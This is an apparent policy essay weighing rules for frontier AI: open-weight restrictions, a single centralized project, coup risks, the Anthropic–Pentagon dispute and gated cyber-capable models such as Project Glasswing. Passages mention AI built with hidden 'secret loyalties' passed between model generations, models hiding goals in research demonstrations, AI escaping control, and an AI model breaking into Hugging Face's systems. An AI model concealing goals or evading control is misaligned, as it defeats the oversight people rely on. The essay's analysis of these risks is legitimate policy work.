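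A Chinese law could change d far more than a US one. In October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The draft's thresholds include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which the company said in July it would release with open weights, has 2.4 trillion. Publishing weights makes them available abroad, so a developer of such a model might need a licence first. The commerce ministry described the controls as limited, said they would not cover access through online services, and took comments until 15 November. If the final text covers publication, foreign attackers will wait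 longer for the strongest open models, and a Chinese ministry will control the length of the delay.

### Who loses power when open models disappear

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, released on 24 July 2026, argues against restrictions. Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many smaller technology companies also signed it. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace. But they argue that open models let customers keep their own data, adapt the model and move to another provider, whereas relying on a few closed models gives a few companies control of critical technology and creates single points of failure.

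A single official decision can remove a capability from people who aren't suspected of any wrongdoing. The recent US restriction on two Anthropic models is direct evidence of this. It began on 12 June with a directive from the Commerce Department, as Khawam recounts. When Anthropic disabled the models worldwide, customers who had built products on them had to find replacements for the models immediately. A company running downloaded weights could have kept using its model.

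Dissidents need the same independence for a different reason. Gladstein worries that a closed company's records can reach other people. He writes in the Journal of Democracy that activists he has worked with have used AI assistants to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. A commercial dispute gives his worry some support. In January 2026 a US judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to news organisations suing it for copyright infringement, the Atlantic Council reports. The order required OpenAI to remove identifying details, so it did not expose any activist, but OpenAI could comply only because the conversations were on its servers.

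The hardware needed to run a strong model at home weakens this argument. Laptops that manufacturers planned to sell from autumn 2026 have up to 128 gigabytes of memory and can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters. Even if each parameter took up only half a byte, Kimi K3 would need about 1,400 gigabytes, the memory of eleven such laptops. A dissident who wants to use Kimi K3 therefore has to send her requests to a company that hosts it, and that company can read them.

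So the largest open models mainly give power to organisations with servers, including startups, universities, smaller governments and the hosting companies that compete to offer the same model at a lower price. This disperses power, though less than advocates often describe. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) warned in *Open-Access AI* that open weights are no panacea for democratizing the technology. The distinction matters to policymakers because a threshold that stopped only the very largest models would have little effect on Gladstein's activists at first. But small models keep improving, partly through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, so a threshold based on danger would eventually reach the models on the activists' laptops.

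The case for national independence is stronger, because most countries can't train a leading model. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries had a public cloud region (a cluster of data centres where companies rent out computing), and only 30 of those countries had the specialized chips that AI requires. The United States held about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters, and China about 15 per cent. A country without such chips can still download a smaller open model and adapt it to its own language and institutions.

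Rich countries also build on foreign open weights. Rakuten, a Japanese company, used partial government funding to build what was then Japan's largest model on DeepSeek's weights, and Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Both countries still depend on foreign developers for the next generation of weights, as China's draft export controls show. But a foreign order can't take away the weights a country already has, a protection Anthropic's customers lacked in June.

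### Whether restriction pushes users out of sight

Gomes argues that if legitimate users lose access and get nothing in return, some will use unauthorized tools, some will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others will move to providers outside Western regulation. This moves activity that was partly auditable to places where almost nobody can audit it. On this view, a restriction's m can be small, or even negative if the restriction raises the risk of misuse. Gomes expects less displacement if the government provides an alternative, such as subsidized access to a monitored cloud service. He prefers to leave weights open and build verification into the chips that run them.

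He supports the argument with evidence that people get round other restrictions. The US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation prohibited. Neither example concerns restrictions on weights, and the employees in the survey were using public AI services, many of which keep their own records.

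Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June 2026, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. The Commerce Department didn't act until 12 June, so most of the fall may have come earlier. Dawn also cites the rising price of closed models as a reason to switch.

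Applying displacement to misuse has a more basic difficulty. An attacker who runs a model on his own machine is already hidden, so a ban cannot drive him further into hiding. Displacement matters for people who use open models through a hosting company, which can keep records and cut them off. Gomes's argument is convincing for limits on hosting, which could send these people to a less careful host abroad. For a ban on publishing new weights, the argument is mostly about the burden on honest users.

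### Where the two sides of 2026 disagree

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the July letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei wrote that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control. He most fears an authoritarian government having better AI than the United States, and he pointed out that rules about open weights would not stop such a government from training its most dangerous model in secret. He supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would put Chinese models further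 behind without restricting anyone's right to publish.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts. The signatories say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran into this problem in July 2026, after an experimental OpenAI model broke into its systems. Hosted models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack, so it used a Chinese open model on its own machines, according to the Atlantic Council. Amodei doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers in general. In biology, he argues, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while building a defence takes years even in the best case. The signatories could be right about computer networks and Amodei about pathogens. Restricting weights has a lower m where it sets defenders back as much as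 attackers.

The other disagreement is about what happens to an open model that fails a safety test. Amodei would use testing to establish how much risk open models carry and whether anyone can reduce it. If nobody can reduce a given model's risk, a mandatory test achieves nothing unless it blocks publication, so his position amounts to a capability threshold. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions", which leaves room for restricting a model with proven dangers. As stated, the two positions are fairly close. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* tries to combine them. Under its proposal, companies that want legal permission to cooperate on security would have to publish open models on a regular schedule, after an independent evaluation of each.

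Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run their own models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Anthropic competes with those models. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* observes that Amodei's three remedies favour whoever already owns the computing power, and that OpenAI signed a letter defending distillation after accusing DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models in breach of its terms. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. That report doesn't strictly contradict Amodei, because a company can seek restrictions on some open models without wanting to ban them all, but it is a reason to judge each company by the specific rule it asks for.

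*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a broader case for restriction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. The paper argues for *nonproliferation*, which means preventing harm by limiting who obtains a capability. During the Cold War, rival powers cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from spreading because neither side gained if a terrorist group acquired one. The paper proposes that states treat AI capable of mass harm the same way, by tracking advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, protecting model weights from theft, and requiring safeguards against misuse. Publishing such a model's weights would undo both the protection against theft and the safeguards.

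The comparison with uranium fits chips better than weights, because a single published copy of a model can supply everyone, while uranium stays scarce even if some is stolen. Keeping dangerous weights from spreading therefore requires every developer able to build such a model to withhold it, including developers in China. The proposal relies on the United States and China sharing an interest in this, and Amodei also thinks limited cooperation against AI-enabled biological weapons is possible because China would be a victim too. But an agreement that keeps a capability from terrorists also keeps it from countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, and the American and Chinese governments would also hold most of the world's computing power.

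### Scoring the options

The table applies the earlier formula to four choices and gives the results in percentage points of risk removed. The values of m for the joint rules come from the invented example above, and the values of c are guesses. The table leaves out ordinary costs to business.

| Rule | m | c | Misuse 3%, concentration 1% | Misuse 1%, concentration 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
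| No limit on publication | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US-only ban on publishing weights, or on using Chinese ones | 0 | 5% | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Full ban, enforced by the US and China | 33% | 30% | +0.70 | −0.57 |
| Danger threshold, enforced by the US and China | 33% | 10% | +0.90 | +0.03 |

The US-only rules do badly for both people in the table, so their different priorities don't change the verdict. Even someone who fears terrorists above all should reject these rules while the best open models come from outside the US. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* similarly argues that enforcing bans is futile, and recommends preparing for powerful models that anyone can download.

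A full ban that both countries enforced would be a true sign flip. It would hold back dangerous models but also take away the harmless ones that startups, activists and smaller countries use. The threshold has the same m, because the models it exempts add little to the risk of catastrophe, and a lower c, because people can still use them.

The threshold barely passes on the estimates of someone who mainly fears concentrated power, and it would be harmful on those estimates if c were above about 11 per cent. c could easily exceed that, because officials who run the test could fail a rival country's model on a pretext, or lower the threshold each year until it covered everything that competes with the largest companies. The United States and China also have no agreement to enforce the threshold, and China's draft controls use size and ranking as criteria, neither of which measures danger.

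The US-only score would change if a US company were about to publish the first open model that gives real help with building a pathogen. Chinese developers might then need months to match it, so d would no longer be zero, and a US threshold would be worth having until they did.

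## Deciding whether to concentrate computing power and development in one project

A rule against publishing a dangerous model's weights does little good if someone steals them, since the thief can sell them or put them online. Every additional company that trains such a model gives thieves another target. Some proposals would therefore move the most advanced development into one heavily guarded project, run by the US government or closely tied to it, which would leave whoever controlled the project with no domestic rival.

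### The range of options

In the mildest version, several companies keep training their own models while a government regulates them and sets security standards. A stricter version requires each company to get a central body's approval before it trains a significantly more capable model. A government could pool the companies' chips into one project, either by merging the companies or by closing every project except the leading one. Several governments could also run a project jointly.

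Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar updated in March 2025, compares one project with several. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the paper, "Western" mostly means American, because it forecasts no serious developers outside the United States and China. It counts development as centralized only when a single project does all the pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

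By that definition, an approval body doesn't centralize anything. One reader objected that rules strict enough to work would put the same decisions in one place. Davidson and Hadshar replied that controlling who may start a training run is importantly different from one project having sole control of the technology. That seems right, though an approval body that refused all but one applicant would create a single project even if nobody had voted for one.

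### Whether one project is harder to rob

A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, more money to spend on them, and access to the government's best protection. Davidson and Hadshar expect that, all else equal, it would be harder to steal from than several companies.

Commenters on the essay made this case more forcefully than the essay did. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a group of companies is only as secure as its weakest member. One commenter illustrated this with invented numbers, in which a single project has a 50 per cent chance of having its weights stolen. If attackers had to split their effort among three companies, each company's risk might be only 33 per cent, but the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. To match the single project, each company would have to reduce its own risk to about 21 per cent.

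Davidson and Hadshar accept that one project would probably be more secure, but they say the question is whether several projects can be secure enough. They expect the US government could protect between two and five projects to security level 4 and maybe level 5, though they say they are not security experts. Level 5 is the top of a scale for protecting model weights from increasingly capable attackers. Much of the case for a single project depends on how many projects the government could protect this well, and neither side offers much evidence about that.

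A single project would also be a more valuable target, so foreign states might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. It might even have more staff to monitor. Davidson and Hadshar imagine three companies with 100 employees each being replaced by a crash programme with 1,000, any of whom could be a spy. In the commenter's example, the single project would lose its whole advantage if heavier attacks raised its risk from 50 to 70 per cent.

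Davidson and Hadshar doubt that centralizing would do much to keep model weights from China, because China is one of the most competent attackers and would want the weights more if it feared falling behind. They think centralizing is more likely to stop less capable thieves, which is what matters to someone who mainly fears terrorists. But as long as Chinese open models stay only months behind, stealing an American model gives terrorists a head start of months over waiting for a comparable Chinese one.

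### Whether it would slow the race

Companies that race each other have a reason to neglect safety and security. Merging them into one project removes that rivalry, although teams inside the project may still compete. Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could also remove much of it, and that competition has some good effects, since companies scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. One commenter had seen little of this. The commenter argued that much of the published research had no direct application to products, and that a company that solved a major safety problem could not share the solution without giving its competitors valuable secrets. In a later reply, one of the pair admitted being more worried about races than before, and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

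Anthropic has since shown that a company can slow down without a merger. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian report citing the news agency AFP, describes the company's decision to add six weeks of safety work to each new model until at least January 2027. The leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay uses up a good part of any lead. Anthropic estimates that it leads the large Chinese developers by six to twelve months, and a single American project could in principle spend all of that time on safety.

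The project's lead over China would determine whether it still had that much time. Pooling American chips should speed up the work and lengthen the lead, which would let the project pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the American project. And a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. Forethought calls the overall effect on the race with China unclear, but guesses that centralizing would probably intensify the race.

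Some commenters saw bureaucratic delay as an advantage of the project because it would leave more time to make AI safe. The paper described this view as reasonable but preferred to have competent people choose what to slow down.

### What the project would do to the balance of power

The paper argues more confidently that centralizing would concentrate power, though with less confidence about how much. The project would have more resources than any single company has now, and no other western developer would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have little reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI than they would get from competing companies. It would be closer to the government, because a president can supervise one project far more closely than five.

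A government could build limits into the project's design. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access, or confine the project to pre-training and safety testing. It could also forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such limits would last. Unlike a company, which loses customers to rivals if it stops selling good products, the project would lose nothing if it stopped sharing its models, unless someone could enforce the rule.

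They tentatively conclude that centralizing is probably net bad because it concentrates power. They would change their minds if a single project could be made secure but several could not, if regulation failed to restrain racing companies, if China barely responded, or if the danger from spreading world-ending technologies or from uncontrolled AI were large enough to outweigh everything else. They estimate a less than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, which is lower than many of their readers' estimates.

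One of those readers reached the opposite conclusion by applying Bostrom's urn to AI projects. Each project is another draw that might produce an uncontrollable system. At a 5 per cent risk per project, five projects carry a risk of about 23 per cent. The authors answered that projects can also help each other, since one careful developer that found a reliable safety method could show the rest that it was possible. They also fear an uncontrolled system more when no other powerful AI exists to oppose it. AI that escapes everyone's control is a separate risk from misuse and concentrated power, but it explains why some people who care about both still favour one project.

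Other supporters argue that centralization is coming anyway, so it is better to design it well and early. Davidson and Hadshar would accept this argument if centralization were inevitable, but they reply that rising training costs favour fewer projects, not necessarily just one. If revenues are more than twice the cost of training, two developers can split the market and both cover their costs. To stop a leader from getting too far ahead, a government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Officials who want to be involved for national security reasons can sign contracts with companies without merging them.

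### Sharing one project among governments

The US government can regulate a race between American companies, but not one between the United States and China. One participant in the discussion of the essay pointed out that, in this respect, the argument for merging national efforts is stronger than the argument for merging companies. Another thought that states able to steal the model weights would have less reason to do so if they were members of the joint project.

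Members of a joint project might still run secret projects and pass them whatever their scientists learned in the shared one. A government with a secret project would be tempted to send its best people there instead. Davidson and Hadshar considered it very unlikely that the United States and China would agree to a joint project.

A joint project might be harder for a single president to capture, since the other members would have their own armies and their own reasons to object. But if one member gained control, there would be no developer outside the project. Bostrom's singleton has the same weakness, since nobody could easily replace it if it stopped representing everybody. The value of c for an international project therefore depends almost entirely on its voting rules and on who physically holds the chips. Chip-level monitoring might help members verify that nobody was running a rival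 project, but it would not determine who controls the joint one.

### How the number of projects affects the risk of a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. The paper considers systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It identifies three risk factors, and the number of projects affects each differently.

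The first is AI that is loyal to an institution's leader. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems replace those people and obey one person, that protection disappears. Having several developers helps only modestly, because a head of state can demand obedient systems from any supplier. But it lets the armed forces buy from several independent suppliers, as the paper recommends, so a would-be dictator has to corrupt all of them rather than a single project.

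AI could also have *secret loyalties*, meaning that it appears to serve the law while working for someone else. A chief executive could tell the company's AI workers to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, until the compromised systems were running military equipment. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Rival developers have experts who might detect a secret loyalty in someone else's model, but fierce competition also gives a chief executive an excuse to skip the internal checks that would catch it, so adding developers doesn't always reduce this risk. Audits for secret loyalties and rules against AI assisting coups are useful however many projects there are.

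The number of projects matters most for the remaining factor, exclusive access to powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If an AI needed as much computing power as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies at once. The head of a single project could use them all to work on propaganda, legal loopholes or new weapons while everyone else had older systems. If there were several comparable projects, people trying to stop a coup could have similarly capable AI.

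"AI-Enabled Coups" concludes that the risk of a coup is significantly higher with a single project, though still serious with several. It advises governments to avoid centralizing unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks. The paper doesn't estimate how much higher the risk is, and its argument assumes that the projects stay roughly equal in capability. Once AI does most AI research, the leading project may improve so fast that its rivals can no longer check it, and having several projects would then offer little more protection than having one.

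### What happened when one company refused the Pentagon

The case against a single project depends on independent developers being able to restrain a government. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested whether they can.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

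On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave them three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If they still refused, he would designate the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to comply.

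Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In an internal memo that later reached the press, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the department accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like those it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Whether the limits are equally strict depends on the contracts'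 exact wording. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The department had made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, since they had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the same product and had kept negotiating after the designation. She accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.

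The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its policy views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

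Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of defence contract work. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

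The two courts also described Anthropic's power differently. The evidence in the California case was that the limits on military use existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The Washington majority stressed that Anthropic could train restrictions into a model before delivering it, so Claude might fail to act when a defence system needed it. A model that refuses is a much stronger check than a contract clause, but it also gives power to an unelected company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that the military faces operational uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

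A developer can check a government by denying it a capability or by exposing what it wants. Adding developers makes denial less likely and exposure more likely. Suppose each supplier independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing a troubling demand. A government with one supplier is denied the capability half the time. With four suppliers, the chance that all refuse falls to about 6 per cent, but the chance that at least one refuses and can tell the public why rises to about 94 per cent. Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows why denial failed in 2026. Exposure worked because the public learned of the demand and a judge examined it.

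A single project might not have that same 50 per cent chance of refusing. Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers, and it could sue because it was a separate company. The head of a government project would have neither advantage, and the president might be able to dismiss him.

Even separate companies can depend on each other. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI subsidiary, whose Grok model competes with Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX is also a military contractor, so Hegseth's February order, taken literally, would have forbidden the deal. A government that can't make a developer comply may be able to cut off its access to chips, so there are fewer independent checks than companies.

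### Scoring the options

To estimate m, suppose that weights stolen from US companies account for a quarter of misuse risk, and start from the commenter's 70 per cent chance of theft with three companies. Government-grade security that halved each company's risk would lower that chance to about 42 per cent. The same security would lower a single project's risk from 50 to 25 per cent. Multiplying the proportional fall from 70 per cent by one quarter gives an m of about 10 per cent for three secured companies and 16 per cent for one secured project.

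The values of c are guesses. A security mandate gives the government a little more control over companies. A project without effective limits might double the risk from concentrated power, and one with effective limits might raise it by 30 per cent. The results are in percentage points of risk removed.

| Option | m | c | Misuse 3%, concentration 1% | Misuse 1%, concentration 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
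| Three companies with government-grade security | 10% | 2% | +0.28 | +0.04 |
| One project, limits hold | 16% | 30% | +0.18 | −0.74 |
| One project, no effective limits | 16% | 100% | −0.52 | −2.84 |

Neither person would favor the project without effective limits. Only someone who thought misuse more than six times as dangerous as concentrated power would favor it. Compared with doing nothing, the project whose limits hold is better for the person who mainly fears misuse and worse for the person who mainly fears concentrated power. But the person who mainly fears misuse still does better with three secured companies, because moving from them to one project adds 6 percentage points to m and 28 to c. That person would have to consider misuse nearly five times as dangerous as concentrated power to prefer the project.

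This ranking depends on the government being able to protect several companies at once. If it could protect only one, the first option would score about zero or slightly below, and the project whose limits held would be the best choice for someone who mainly fears misuse. That person would have to trust the limits to hold even after the project became more powerful than the courts and legislators meant to enforce them.

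## Deciding who gets early or exclusive access to dangerous capabilities

Even when several companies compete, a new capability starts out with whichever company trained the model. If the model can break into well-defended computers, that company has to decide who else may use it and when. Selling it to everybody gives criminals a weapon, while keeping it in-house stops hospitals and banks from using it to find their own weaknesses. The usual compromise is gated access, and the several versions tried in the United States in 2026 gave power to different people.

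### What a gatekeeper has to settle

The developer, a government, or both together can choose who gets access to a dangerous capability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent agency that would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely regulate themselves. A similar body could also approve users.

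A gatekeeper needs criteria for choosing who gets access, such as what applicants protect, who they are, or what they plan to do with the model. Choosing the largest infrastructure companies covers the software that reaches the most people, but it leaves out volunteers who maintain small programs those companies depend on. Vague criteria are worse because they let a gatekeeper favor its friends.

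*Early access* can last for weeks and ends when everyone else gets the model. *Exclusive access* can last indefinitely, so a hospital that is never approved falls further behind with every new model. Early access can gradually become exclusive access if the approved group receives something better each time the public catches up.

An applicant who is denied access can challenge the decision only if the gatekeeper explains it and someone else has the authority to overturn it. Without an appeal, outsiders can't tell whether a denial was a mistake or favouritism.

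### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic limited access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. Partners in the programme, called Project Glasswing, include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cisco.

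Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse the code in these projects, and volunteers often maintain them. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as serious. Human experts, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had told them about. A typical fix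 took two weeks, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

The backlog remained in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which about a tenth had reached a maintainer and 202, less than 1 per cent, were recorded as fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent as serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, but he took these numbers from Anthropic's public ledger. The company's dashboard listed 421 fixes, compared with the ledger's 202.

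The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic reports to other people's projects, so it probably misses most of what companies repaired in their own code. Outsiders therefore can't easily measure Glasswing's benefit. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. He also denies, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. His complaint about the missing details is fair, but his denial is hard to reconcile with tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

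Knowing about unrepaired flaws also gives Anthropic power, which its critics rarely mention. By September the company held more than 23,000 findings that it had not yet entered in its ledger. Many may be false or trivial, but the rest are a list of ways to break into software that much of the world uses. A thief or a disloyal employee could do a lot of damage with it.

#### Whether a company should decide who may defend itself

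Anthropic chose the partners by its own criteria. No regulator or court could order it to admit a water utility it had left out, even though criminals might later attack that utility with a similar model. Anthropic has since added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. This leaves fewer organisations without access, but Anthropic still decides who gets it.

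Who gets access affects the risk of a coup as well as fairness. People planning to seize power may not need an army if they can disable communications or military systems at the right moment, and a model like Mythos reduces the number of skilled people they need to do that. Keeping the model away from plotters and helping operators repair those systems makes such an attack harder. But plotters would then have a strong reason to infiltrate or threaten the company that controls access, and the company's leaders would have a capability that most of their opponents lacked. Glasswing therefore lowers the risk of a coup by outsiders but raises the risk of one that involves insiders.

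The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects that gated releases and export controls concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. It also argues that they draw money and attention away from resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks whoever has the capability. For example, it cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the budget of the agency that protects civilian government networks. The proposal shows that the government neglected resilience, but not that gating was the cause. A government could both restrict a model and pay for better defences.

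Supporters of early access reply that it is itself a way to improve defences, because it gives defenders time to make repairs. In May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. If that was true, a general release would have helped attackers immediately, and withholding the model from everyone would not have helped defenders. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It expects an open model with similar abilities within a year, which makes the months before then more valuable to defenders. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long a restriction should last and what else governments should do in the meantime.

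Some of the repair work did not require restricted access. In three weeks, companies used Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic sold publicly, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They were fixing their own code, which is faster than asking a volunteer to do it. Exclusive access to the best model seems to have mattered less than having someone with the time and authority to install a fix.

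On 9 June, two months after the programme began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against cyberattacks. It gave a small number of Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The public could now use a model of this class for most purposes, but early access had become exclusive access for the work that had made Mythos Preview famous.

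### The executive order of 2 June 2026

While Anthropic was preparing that release, the US government claimed a role in such decisions. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models.

Under the order, agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to select those partners. The order says that none of this authorizes a mandatory licence.

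Because the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, private defenders may wait up to a month longer than they would have under Glasswing, while officials study a capability that almost nobody else has. The NSA protects American military systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it has its own reasons to want access first. The order mentions limits on how the government may use the models but leaves them to be defined in the framework.

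The order promised defenders help that a company might have little commercial reason to offer. It directed officials to give operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, which addresses the bottleneck more directly than another scanning programme would.

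Administration officials had earlier considered a 90-day review period, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026). According to the same analysis, the order gives the government a role in deciding who receives early access, and the voluntary process is likely to become nearly mandatory in practice because a company that stays out risks reputational damage and closer national security scrutiny. An organisation that fails to become a trusted partner can't use the order to challenge the decision in court, because the order explicitly creates no enforceable right against the government.

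The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The ability to help someone design a pathogen would not make a model qualify, so the order does not directly address biological weapons.

#### The August framework

The Trump administration finished its AI framework in time for a meeting with companies on 4 August, but an official would not say what it contained (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Selected technology companies saw a preview. Officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

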